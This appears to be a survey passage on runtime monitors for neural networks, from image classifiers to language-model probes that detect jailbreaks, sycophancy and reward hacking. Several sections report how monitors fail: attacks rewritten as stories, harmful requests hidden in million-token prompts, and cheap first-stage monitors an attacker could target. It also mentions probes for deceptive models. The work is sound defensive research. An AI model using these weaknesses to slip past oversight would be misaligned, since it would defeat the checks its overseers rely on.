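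The results of outlier exposure depend heavily on the outliers used in training. In the 2022 benchmark, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only about 0.76, and the network trained with it on CIFAR-100 classified only 51.4% of familiar images correctly, compared with 77.1% after ordinary training. The outliers in that test included objects from the familiar classes, so the network was probably learning to assign low confidence to objects it was supposed to recognize. When Zhang and colleagues removed the overlapping classes, accuracy was 76.8%. Even without the overlap, they found that the method helps mainly when the test images resemble the training outliers.

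VOS had almost no effect in this benchmark. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.877 for near images and 0.908 for far ones, compared with 0.876 and 0.912 for the energy score on an ordinary network. The two were also nearly equal on a 200-class version of ImageNet. These tests covered only image classifiers, so VOS may still be useful for object detectors.

Most training-time methods reduced accuracy on familiar images by less than one percentage point. One exception was CSI, which trains a network to compare altered versions of images and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 61.6%. Even a loss of one percentage point matters for safety, because it adds 100 wrong answers per 10,000 inputs, and the monitor has to catch at least that many additional errors before the change reduces the residual hazard.

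Developers can also combine the two approaches. AugMix trains a network on mixtures of distorted images and was not designed for detection. When Zhang and colleagues applied ASH to a network trained with AugMix, the AUROC for near images on ImageNet-1K rose from 0.782 to 0.822, the best result in their study. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.6%.

### Later comparisons

Retraining a model to be more accurate doesn't always make post-hoc monitoring easier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc methods on 56 versions of a ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. Average detection of unfamiliar images improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original training recipe, and then declined slightly. Some newer recipes blend pairs of training images. This makes the network more accurate but also compresses its activations,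 so the activations for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

The combination of training recipe and monitor accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. Methods such as ASH and ReAct did best or nearly best on the original recipe, which their designers probably used when developing them. An engineer who retrains a model to make it more accurate may therefore need a different monitor.

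Krumpl and colleagues also measured how well three of the scores separate the network's wrong answers on familiar images from its right ones. The maximum softmax probability had an average AUROC of 0.85, the nearest-neighbor distance 0.63 and Gram 0.50. Gram, which checks how activations in many layers vary together, had the second-best average rank for detecting unfamiliar images, but it was no better than chance at detecting errors. (Zhang and colleagues had found Gram to be one of the weaker methods even for unfamiliar images, so its high rank may depend on the test images or the implementation.)

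*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared post-hoc and training-based scores on networks trained in three ways, each of which added something to ordinary training, such as an extra confidence output or an option to abstain. Simple scores based on the softmax values were the best at detecting misclassified images, for both convolutional and transformer networks. This is fairly strong evidence against retraining an image classifier just to catch its ordinary mistakes, at least before trying a softmax threshold.

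### Retraining only the last layers

A compromise is to copy the model's final layers, retrain the copy as a monitor and leave the original unchanged. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared this method with probes for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a language model into giving dangerous information, in this case about biological weapons. Anthropic had been using separate language models as classifiers. Having the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku check prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, increased the computation needed by about 25%.

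The researchers tried three linear probes:

- The mean probe averages the activations over all tokens in the prompt before calculating a score. A short dangerous passage in a long prompt hardly affects this average.
- The moving-average probe scores each token and calculates *m*ₜ = 0.5*s*ₜ + 0.5*m*ₜ₋₁, where *s*ₜ is the score of the current token. The highest *m* is the score for the prompt. If every token scores 0.1 until two in a row score 0.9, *m* rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.7, however long the prompt is.
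- The suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads the activations at the last token.

The partly retrained classifiers use the same question. Each shares the main model's early layers but has its own copy of the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers, which is trained to complete the text with "harmful" or "not". The main model still uses its original layers to answer, so disconnecting this monitor would not affect its answers. Cunningham and colleagues decided against training the main model to detect jailbreaks because doing so could affect its other abilities, complicate its training and make the defense harder to patch.

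The researchers trained all the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 successful attacks by people trying to break an earlier defense. The researchers compared detection rates at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, giving the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. These low rates matter most for a service with mostly harmless users, but performance at them has little effect on an ordinary AUROC.

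The table compares the results with those of separate classifiers that use 0.6%, 2%, 9% or 25% as much computation as the main model. Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret, so the compute figures for the mean and moving-average probes and for the retrained layer are only illustrative.

| Monitor | Added computation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
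| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About as good as the 25% classifier |

The retrained layer did better than the suffix probe even though both used the same question, so the activations contain useful information that a linear probe misses. Retraining more than one layer did not clearly improve the results.

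The cheap monitors were also useful for deciding which prompts to send to a full-size classifier. The cost of such a system is

*C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂,

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of the cheap and the expensive monitor, and *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the cheap one passes on. If the moving-average probe passes on 5% of them, the total is 0.1% + 5% × 100% = 5.1% of the main model's cost. With either this probe or the single retrained layer in front, the cost fell by a factor of more than ten without a significant loss in detection. Some combinations even did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone, probably because the two monitors raised false alarms on different prompts.

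The study's main weakness is that nobody attacked these monitors directly. The people who wrote the successful attacks were targeting other models and did not know about the probes. An attacker who can reliably fool the monitor that uses less compute never has to get past the one that uses more. The smaller classifiers might also have done better with more training.

### The engineering case for leaving the model alone

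Test results apply only to the weights that were tested. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 10,000 test images, and engineers have checked that none of these errors is dangerous. After retraining, the model may still be wrong on 100 images, but not the same 100, so the engineers have to repeat the check even though the accuracy is unchanged. If they add a post-hoc monitor instead, the old results still apply to the model, and they can later replace the monitor without changing the model. Schotschneider and colleagues add that retraining a deployed system for every new kind of failure is impractical.

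*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) lists the objectives that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out in 2021 for a landing system based on a neural network. Applicants should document the training, show that it is reproducible and evaluate the trained model on test data. They should also assess the effects of any optimization that may change the model's behavior, such as removing weights to make the network smaller. A retrained model would need much of this evidence again.

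A monitor can also help with approval. Under the same guidance, applicants have to decide whether their evidence about training and explainability is enough. If it isn't, they need another way to reduce the risk, and a monitor with a safe fallback is an obvious candidate.

However, a monitor that learned from data needs its own evidence. He and Schumann describe an aviation standard, ASTM F3269, in which a monitor switches from an untrusted AI component to a trusted backup. That monitor is conventional software with its own certification. A box monitor is fairly close to conventional software because it only compares numbers with stored limits, but those limits still come from data. Using one neural network to monitor another raises the same certification problem again. Leaving the model unchanged preserves the evidence about the model, but engineers still have to show that the model and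 the monitor are safe together.

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, intended to fit the EU AI Act's requirements. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency opened a three-month consultation on them and planned a second proposal for 2026.

For cars, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because a system isn't good enough for its task, even if nothing is broken, such as when a camera network misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles and includes errors caused by inadequate outputs. Under either document, keeping the weights unchanged can preserve evidence, but it doesn't excuse a known weakness. If the network regularly misses pedestrians in low sun and the monitor can't catch these errors, the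 manufacturer has to restrict where the car drives, add another sensor or improve the model.

### The case for changing the model

A gray-box monitor can't use distinctions that the model has never learned, such as the one between cats and dogs in the earlier example. But training can make a network represent more. RotPred, for example, also trains the network to recognize how far an image has been rotated, which requires details that may not matter for the class. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, RotPred reached an AUROC of 0.927 for near images on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.906 for the best post-hoc method. On ImageNet-1K, it reached only 0.765, compared with 0.782 for ASH, possibly because telling 1,000 classes apart already requires a network to represent many details.

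Pretraining on more varied data can help as well. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of DINOv2, a large model pretrained on unlabeled images. This classifier was better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same size at recognizing familiar images and in every test with unfamiliar ones. Engineers who can't replace a certified model could run a network like this beside it as a separate monitor, though this would require extra computation.

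### When the model is updated later

Developers eventually update most deployed models, and a monitor built for the old version may then fail. Suppose a box monitor accepts activations between 0.3 and 0.52 for ReLU unit 212. An update doubles the unit's incoming weights and bias and halves its outgoing weights. The model's answers stay the same, but an activation of 0.4 is now 0.8, so the monitor rejects it. Real updates are rarely this simple. If developers retrain from new random weights, unit 212 may respond to completely different features, and its old range has no meaning for the new network.

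Engineers therefore have to run the new model on the reference data again and recalculate the ranges, class means or stored activations. They also have to retrain any probes and check every threshold. The best type of monitor may have changed too. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier developed a way to choose a new one without examples of unfamiliar images. It uses eight measurements of the last hidden layer, such as how tightly each class's activations cluster together, to recommend a shortlist of scores. When they fitted it on one network architecture and tested it on another, the performance gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best score available was 55–80% smaller than when they always used the strongest single score.

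Updates can also weaken a monitor that never reads the model's activations. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested a neural network that drives a simulated car. The monitor was a conventional program that used laser data to trigger emergency braking. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on 2,400 trips with different amounts of traffic. They replayed the trips that had ended in a crash and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. The table compares the second version with the fifth.

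| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor: second / fifth | Crashes prevented by monitor: second / fifth | Crashes per km with monitor: second / fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 / 0.29 | 76% / 57% | 0.120 / 0.125 |
| More pedestrians | 0.48 / 0.32 | 73% / 54% | 0.130 / 0.147 |
| More vehicles | 0.69 / 0.51 | 75% / 60% | 0.173 / 0.204 |
| More of both | 0.74 / 0.55 | 74% / 60% | 0.192 / 0.220 |

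The fifth version drove better than the second, but the car with the monitor was less safe when it used the fifth version. It crashed an average of 0.174 times per kilometer, up from 0.154 with the second. If the monitor had still prevented the same share of crashes, the rate would have been 0.107.

A monitor can prevent a smaller share of crashes without the system becoming less safe. Suppose a driving network makes 100 dangerous errors and the monitor catches 80. If further training removes 60 of those 80, the monitor catches only 20 of the remaining 40, but it still misses 20, as before. The system becomes less safe only if the training also introduces new errors that the monitor misses. That must have happened here, since the crash rate with the monitor went up.

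The simulated car was far worse than any real one, and its crash rate with the monitor was still lower than the first version's. In normal traffic, the second and fifth versions differed by only about 4%. Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. They conclude that engineers must retest the whole system after every change to the learned component. They also ask whether training a network on the monitor's alarms would make the problem worse. It might, because the network would learn to avoid exactly the errors that the monitor can catch.

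### Adapting the model and the monitor together

If the model has to learn new classes during operation, the monitor can be updated at the same time. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) calls this active monitoring. The monitor rejects unusual activations and requests the correct labels from a person. These labels are then used as training data for the monitor and a copy of the network.

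Like the box monitor, this one clusters the activations of each class. For each cluster, it stores the center *c*ᵢ of every unit's values and a radius *r*ᵢ. The distance of a new input with activations *p*ᵢ is

*d* = maxᵢ |*c*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ| / *r*ᵢ,

and the monitor uses the nearest cluster of the predicted class. If a unit has a center of 0.4 and a radius of 0.1, an activation of 0.56 gives it a value of 1.6. The monitor raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, which starts at 1.

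What happens next depends on the person's answers:

- If too many alarms turn out to be false, the monitor moves its cluster centers and raises the threshold. The new threshold is *t* + (*d* − *t*) × *s*\*/*s*, where *t* is the old one, *s* is the number of labeled examples collected for the class and *s*\* is the number required to learn a new class. With *t* = 1, *d* = 1.6, *s*\* = 300 and *s* = 600, the threshold rises to 1.3.
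- Once there are enough examples of a new class, the copied network gets a new output layer and learns the class. The monitor then builds clusters for it. The copy also retrains if its performance drops too far.

In the experiments, the networks were initially trained on about half of the classes in each dataset. The table shows the share of correct alarms for three monitors that used the same procedure to update the network. It also compares the accuracy of the updated copy with that of a network trained on all classes from the start.

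| Dataset | Distance monitor | Box monitor | Softmax threshold | Accuracy of updated copy | Accuracy of fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 81% | 60% | 71% | 97% | 99% |
| Clothes | 74% | 54% | 70% | 79% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 61% | 53% | 54% | 79% |
| Traffic signs | 67% | 70% | 75% | 87% | 88% |
| Letters and digits | 81% | 71% | 69% | 71% | 86% |

The distance monitor had the most reliable alarms on four of the five datasets. But these figures don't measure how many new objects it missed, and new classes were much more common in the experiment than they would be for most deployed systems. The experiment also assumed that a person could label images immediately, which isn't possible when a car is about to hit something.

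Rebuilding the monitor can take longer than updating the network. For CIFAR-10, retraining the copy took about four minutes and rebuilding the monitor took about 41, mostly because the method for simplifying the activations was slow. For traffic signs, retraining and rebuilding each took between three and four minutes.

Lukina and colleagues use the updated copy only to help the monitor, not to replace the original network. The copy would be a poor replacement, with an accuracy of 54% on CIFAR-10. But the monitor does change during operation, so a safety engineer would have to justify the rules for updating it as well as its initial settings.

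## What access does a gray-box monitor need?

A post-hoc monitor doesn't change the model's weights, but its designers need data to build it, and the monitor must be able to read the model during operation. The same people don't always have both the data and this access. For example, a supplier may hold a network's training images while the carmaker controls the computer in the car.

### Building the monitor

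Designers usually take the reference examples for a box monitor, a distance score or a probe from the training data, but Henzinger and colleagues note that they don't have to. An engineer who can't get the training images can collect normal images from the system's operating conditions.

The monitor then treats whatever is in the substitute data as normal. If the engineer collects images only in summer, the monitor may reject images of snowy roads that the model learned to handle. If the substitute images show a kind of tunnel that the training data lacked, the monitor will accept images of such tunnels, even if the model is unreliable there.

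Labels let designers group the activations by class and leave out examples the model misclassified. Without labels, designers can group the examples by the class the model predicts, but some misclassified ones will be included. Including them may do little harm to a box monitor. When Guérin and colleagues left out the misclassified training images, the share of errors caught rose by only two percentage points. But their networks made few mistakes on the training images. A model usually makes more mistakes on new data, and each misclassified example can enlarge a box.

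A probe that predicts errors can't do without labels.

Designers can often share a finished monitor without sharing the data used to build it. A box monitor stores only limits on activation values, and Henzinger and colleagues point out that designers can build it incrementally, without storing all the data at once. A nearest-neighbor monitor is harder to share because it stores the activations of individual training images, which may reveal something about those images.

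### Reading the model during operation

Most activation monitors need a tap, which copies the watched layer's values for every input. The monitor can collect these values while the model calculates its answer, so it doesn't have to run the model again.

The amount of data depends on which layer the monitor reads. A last hidden layer with 2,048 units produces about 8 kilobytes per image at four bytes per activation, or 250 kilobytes per second at 30 images per second, which almost any computer can handle. A convolutional layer with 256 filters and 80 × 80 positions produces 1.6 million values per image, or nearly 200 megabytes per second. Designers can avoid moving all of this data by summarizing the layer's activations on the hardware that runs the model, for example with the 11 quantiles that Geissler and colleagues used.

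Gradient-based scores need more than read access to activations, because the backward pass requires the weights and enough memory to store the intermediate results of the forward pass. ThirdEye averages the attention maps of 20 noisy copies of each image, so at 10 images per second it runs 200 forward and 200 backward passes every second.

| Monitor | Examples needed to build it | Labels needed to build it | What it reads during operation | Needs weights or gradients during operation? |
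|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Normal examples to set the threshold | None | Output values | No |
| Boxes | Training data or a substitute | Classes, if available | Watched layer and predicted class | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | Training data or a substitute | Classes | Watched layer | No |
| Nearest neighbors | Training data or a substitute | None | Watched layer | No |
| Gradient-based scores | Normal examples to set the threshold | Usually none | Input and the model's full calculation | Yes |
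| Probe | Right and wrong answers | Which answers were wrong | Watched layer | No |

For any of these monitors, designers may also need examples of failures to compare layers or tune the settings.

### Compiled and quantized models

Researchers usually test monitors on a model in the software they trained it with, where reading a hidden layer takes a few lines of code. Before a model goes into a product, engineers often compile it into a program optimized for a particular chip. The compiled program typically returns only the outputs the engineers asked for. The compiler also merges neighboring steps to save time, so some intermediate values never reach memory.

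A compiler may merge a layer's weighted sums with the ReLU function that follows, so that a monitor can read only the values after ReLU. This could make some monitors ineffective. For example, the clustered monitor by Hashemi and colleagues missed nearly all the errors on CIFAR-10 when it read the last hidden layer after ReLU.

Engineers who have the original model can name the watched layer as an additional output and compile the model again. The weights stay the same, but the new program may round numbers differently or take longer to run, so the engineers have to check that it still gives the same answers on time. Reading the logits, as Dario and colleagues did in their runway experiment, is often easier because they are close to the output. But the logits may also be inaccessible if the compiled program converts them into final detections internally.

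*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes monitors that receive internal states through measuring points that designers plan in advance in a product's software or hardware. One of its design principles is that the monitor must not have an unacceptable effect on the system's safety and security. For example, a measuring point that slows down the brakes would violate this principle. The best time to add a measuring point is therefore before the product's first safety assessment, even if nobody has chosen a monitor yet.

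Quantization causes a different problem. It stores a model's numbers with less precision, often as 8-bit integers, to make the model faster and smaller. Suppose a box has an upper limit of 0.53, and the quantized model can represent only multiples of 0.05. A normal activation of 0.53 is then rounded to 0.55, which exceeds the limit and triggers a false alarm. Designers can prevent this by recording the reference activations from the quantized model on the hardware where it will run. In tests by Azeem and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance gave completely different results on two types of processor even without quantization.

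### Time and memory

Published measurements suggest that simple monitors take little time to build and run once they can read the component's internal values. The slowest box monitor that Henzinger and colleagues tested, the one for traffic signs, needed about 0.7 milliseconds per image on a laptop. None of their monitors took more than four minutes to build.

A box monitor's memory grows with the number of watched units and boxes, not directly with the amount of training data. With one box per class, a monitor for 2,048 units and 1,000 classes needs about 16 megabytes (two limits per unit in each box, at four bytes per limit). Yahiaoui and colleagues set the number of boxes per class to the square root of the number of training images in that class. With 1,000 images per class, that rule gives about 32 boxes per class, and the monitor needs over 500 megabytes. A linear probe on the same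 layer needs only 8 kilobytes.

### Developers, integrators and users

The model's developer is in the easiest position because they have the training data, the labels, the weights and the original model. The developer can also compile the model with a tap before anyone else receives it. However, the developer may lack data from actual operation, especially if customers use the model in unexpected places.

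An integrator who buys a finished component may get no access to its internals. Paul and Zuzak describe a market in which owners license models as black boxes to protect their intellectual property. Owners have reason to worry about exposing activations, because a customer who also sees the logits can reconstruct the last layer. If 2,048 hidden units feed that layer, it has 2,049 unknowns per class (a weight for each unit and a constant), and the customer can solve for all of them using the activations and logits from 2,049 sufficiently varied inputs.

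One compromise is for the supplier to build the monitor into the component and expose only the monitor's score. The integrator can then set the threshold on data from the actual product without seeing any activations, so the supplier reveals far less than it would by giving direct access to them. But the team that trained the model also builds its monitor, so the integrator loses the benefit of a separate team with different assumptions.

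If the supplier refuses, the integrator can still monitor the inputs and outputs. Kaakai and Raffi describe such a monitor for a Renault factory, where a model checks photographs of welds on rear axles. The monitor treats the model as a black box and raises an alarm if a photograph is too dark, too bright or too blurred. An independent laboratory tested it on 11,000 images. It detected 90–100% of the images with medium or strong damage, depending on the type of damage, and 68–79% of its alarms were correct. These figures measure how well the monitor detects damaged images, not how many of the model's errors it would catch.

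A monitor can also measure a chip's power use, as Paul and Zuzak do. They first record a template of the chip's power use in a trusted setting, then compare later measurements with it. On a small microcontroller running four models, their method detected every altered model in 1,600 test cases, with no false alarms, using five runs of the model each time. The method checks only whether a model has been altered, so an unaltered model that misreads a stop sign would pass. It also requires physical access to the chip, so it can't be used for models that run in someone else's data center.

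People who use a model through an online interface usually have the least access. They can check the answers and any probabilities the interface returns, but they can't use boxes, distances or probes on the model's own activations unless the provider runs the monitor for them.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, read every layer and calculate gradients. But developers don't always release the training data with the weights, so a monitor may have to be based on substitute data. Someone who uses an open-weight model through another company's interface doesn't control the copy that answers, and that company may have quantized the model or added its own instructions.

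### Outside auditors and the EU code of practice

Auditors need temporary access to test a model and perhaps to check the developer's monitor. Casper and colleagues grade this access from black-box to white-box. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme. The project, which Google supported, drew on workshops with AI developers, evaluators and security experts. The scheme lists reading a model's internals separately from changing them, which fits the definition of a gray-box monitor well. An auditor at the middle of its three levels can read selected activations, and one at the highest level can read all activations and the weights.

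*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the EU's code of practice as a voluntary tool that helps developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Companies that sign it agree to give their evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its activations, gradients, logits, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. Under the code, an appropriate evaluation period for most risks is at least 20 business days.

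The same access extends to independent outside evaluators, whom the companies must normally involve. A company doesn't need them if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already met the code's conditions, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

The code grants access to activations only "as appropriate", and Hurel and colleagues point out that it doesn't define what that means in practice. A company could therefore argue that a particular test needs only the model's answers, and the evaluator would have to show why that isn't enough.

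Several rules protect the company's secrets. Outside evaluators need their own security procedures and must agree not to disclose commercially confidential information. The company should run background checks on contractors who might get access to unreleased weights. It should also authorize only the people and software that need access, review their authorization at least every six months, and have a security team examine any software that can reach the weights. An activation tap would probably need such an examination, because it runs inside the program that holds the weights. The code also suggests limiting the rate of output, which would slow any attempt to collect enough activations to reconstruct a layer.

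Besides indirect access that keeps auditors from copying the weights, Casper and colleagues suggest having auditors work in a secure room on the company's premises. Legal agreements can add penalties for leaks, as in other industries with outside audits. An auditor could train and test a probe under any of these arrangements and leave with only the results.

EU regulators can demand more access. The European Commission's *Article 92* page describes its power to evaluate general-purpose models to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. Under a July 2026 regulation, what the Commission may request includes the weights, the infrastructure hosting the model, and permission to inspect and modify the system's state while using it (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). This access can be as deep as that of the company's own employees.

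None of these rules gives anyone a right to permanent access to a model's internals. They cover evaluations of general-purpose models, so they don't help a carmaker that wants to monitor a licensed pedestrian detector on the road.

### Does the monitor need the original activations?

Someone who can't read a model's activations as it runs may still have a copy of the model and a record of what the original read and wrote. They can run the record through the copy and monitor the resulting activations. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a monitor's performance drops when these activations come from a slightly different context than the original ones.

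The main task was to detect sycophancy, defined here as giving an answer because the user hinted at it. Four open-weight language models read anecdotes from an online forum and judged whether the author had behaved wrongly. Each model did this once with a hint from the user, such as "I think the author is in the wrong", and once without. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer. The monitor had to determine whether the hint had changed the answer or the model would have given it anyway.

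In the other task, the model had to accept or reject a proposed change to a program. The hint was a note in the retrieved data claiming that a human reviewer had already approved the change. The researchers could test only the two smaller models on this task because the larger ones almost always accepted or always rejected the changes.

The monitor is a small set of additional weights that become active only after the model has answered. The researchers then ask the model whether its answer would have changed without the hint, and train the additional weights to answer "yes" or "no" correctly. While answering, the monitor can use the internal states that the unmodified model stored for every earlier token. The monitor doesn't affect the original answer, so it passes the disconnection test for gray-box monitors.

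Oldfield and colleagues trained separate monitors on the original context and on three altered versions:

- **Paraphrase:** another language model rewrote the user's text.
- **Single message:** the wording stayed the same, but the whole conversation was packed into one message from the user.
- **Added instruction:** the wording and format stayed the same, but a new instruction at the start described the conversation as a replay.

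Each monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run. The table shows the mean AUROC over five training runs on the forum task. The last row is a score that needs no training and measures how much more probability the model assigned to its answer than to the alternative.

| What the monitor reads | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original context | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
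| Added instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the original answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original context was always best, but its lead over the best altered version was only 0.004 to 0.014. The 95% confidence interval for this lead included zero for only one of the four models, Gemma 4 12B. These intervals may be somewhat too narrow because the five runs reshuffled the same examples.

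On the programming task, the original context again scored about 0.01 higher than the best altered version. Packing everything into a single message lowered performance more here, by 0.036 for Qwen3-14B and 0.053 for Gemma 4 12B. That version also left out the instructions for using tools, so missing parts of the context may do more harm when a model works as an agent. The simple probability score did slightly better than any trained monitor for Gemma 4 12B (0.82 compared with 0.80), but was close to chance for Qwen3-14B, at 0.56.

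The original context helped more in cases where paraphrasing would have changed the correct verdict. These cases made up about 15% of the examples in the forum task, and in them the model's answer without the hint depended on the exact wording. All the monitors did worse on these cases, but the one trained on the original context had the highest average for every model. The probability score's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on them than on the rest.

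These results show that the activations a monitor reads don't have to come from the original run. The results don't show that a monitor can do without activations, because every trained monitor in the experiment read them from the same model that had given the answer.

Even the "original" states in the experiment came from a replay. Oldfield and colleagues recorded the exact tokens and ran them through the model again because this was easier than saving the states. For Qwen3-14B, they compared this method with monitors that continued directly from the live run and found almost no difference. Someone with a complete transcript and an exact copy of the model can therefore expect to lose very little by replaying it. Randomness in the model's word choice doesn't affect the replay, because the transcript already contains the chosen words.

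The transcript has to be complete, including any hidden instructions, tool results and reasoning. A user who sees only a summary of the reasoning can't replay it exactly. The experiment avoided this problem by turning reasoning off and limiting each answer to one token. The copy also has to match the original, so the researchers used the same software versions and numerical precision for both runs. An outsider may not be able to do that.

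Replay saves developers a great deal of storage. Suppose a language model has 40 layers with 5,000 activations each. At two bytes per activation, saving all of them for a conversation of 1,000 tokens takes 400 megabytes, while the text takes a few kilobytes. A developer can keep the text and later apply a monitor that didn't exist at the time of the conversation. Replay is less suitable for stopping an answer before anyone acts on it, because it requires another run of the model. It also needs memory for a copy of the model, which is about 28 gigabytes for 14 billion weights at two bytes each.

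An engineer could use the same approach for a compiled image network by running a readable copy beside it. The copy would reproduce errors that come from the weights and the image, but not a memory fault in the chip that runs the original. The monitor could therefore receive normal activations from the copy while the car received a wrong answer from the original.

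## Do activation monitors work for language models and robot policies?

An image classifier gives one answer per image, which a person can usually check by looking at the image. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and a robot policy, the program that chooses a robot's movements, makes hundreds of small decisions before a task succeeds or fails. Designers of monitors for these systems have to decide what counts as a bad case and how to combine many scores into one alarm.

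### What the monitor should detect

Most requests to a language model have no single correct reply. There are many good ways to explain a famous data breach, for example, and an explanation that helps a student may also help an attacker. Designers therefore often build monitors to detect something other than wrong answers. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions mistakes, unauthorized actions and unapproved strategies as targets for monitoring AI agents. Early work by Anthropic used linear probes to recognize prompts that would make a deceptive model misbehave. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes meant to detect when agents cheat on a task to earn a reward. Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so it has an interest in the result.

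Some of these targets are easy to label. Researchers can find out whether a model will refuse a request by giving it the request and checking the response. Harmful content is harder to label because a person or another model has to compare the text with a written policy, and their mistakes end up in the monitor's training data. Deception is harder still, because a false statement may be either a lie or an honest mistake.

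Once the cases have labels, the safety metrics for image models still apply. For example, the availability cost becomes the number of harmless requests the monitor blocks, as a share of all requests.

### From token scores to a verdict

A probe can score every token, but a monitor has to combine those scores into one decision about the whole text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this. The probes use activations from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The hardest test used prompts of up to a million tokens, in which a harmful request appeared before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

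Averaging fails on such prompts, as with Anthropic's mean probe, because the harmful request is too small a part of the text to affect the mean much. Taking the highest score instead can cause false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of raising an alarm.

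As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that calculates a weighted average for every window of ten consecutive tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and uses the highest average. The table compares it with simpler methods and with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text itself. The last column covers attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
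|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Learned weights over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Highest token scores | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The windows let the probe handle long prompts even though it had trained only on short ones. Training on long prompts took 22 times the resources. Wording remained a problem, since the selected probe missed over 40% of the rewritten attacks. The moving average, which had done well in Anthropic's earlier comparison of low-compute monitors, flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

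Monitors that stop a reply while the model is writing it have to judge unfinished exchanges, but their training labels describe whole ones. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns to chemical weapons. Ordinary training pushes the probe toward a 50% probability of harm for that paragraph.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, solve this in Anthropic's newer jailbreak monitor by changing how much each token counts in training. They first average the probe's logits over 16 tokens, which keeps a single odd token from causing an alarm. They then weight the penalty at position *t* by

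*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ),

where *z̄*ₜ is the averaged logit and τ is a constant, set to 1. If an exchange had only two positions, with logits of −3 and 3, their weights would be 0.25% and 99.75%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore treat the opening paragraph as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm dominates the penalty. That is appropriate, because one alarm is enough to block the rest of the reply.

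Both changes reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them worked best. The probe also did better the more layers it read, up to all of them. But adding earlier layers to the last ones had not necessarily helped with errors on ordinary images.

### Predicting a robot's failures

A robot monitor has to raise its alarm early enough for a person or another system to intervene. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested whether activations contain such a warning. OpenVLA is an open model with 7 billion weights that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it unchanged in a simulator on five object-handling tasks, 20 times each. The robot succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with normal images, and in 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

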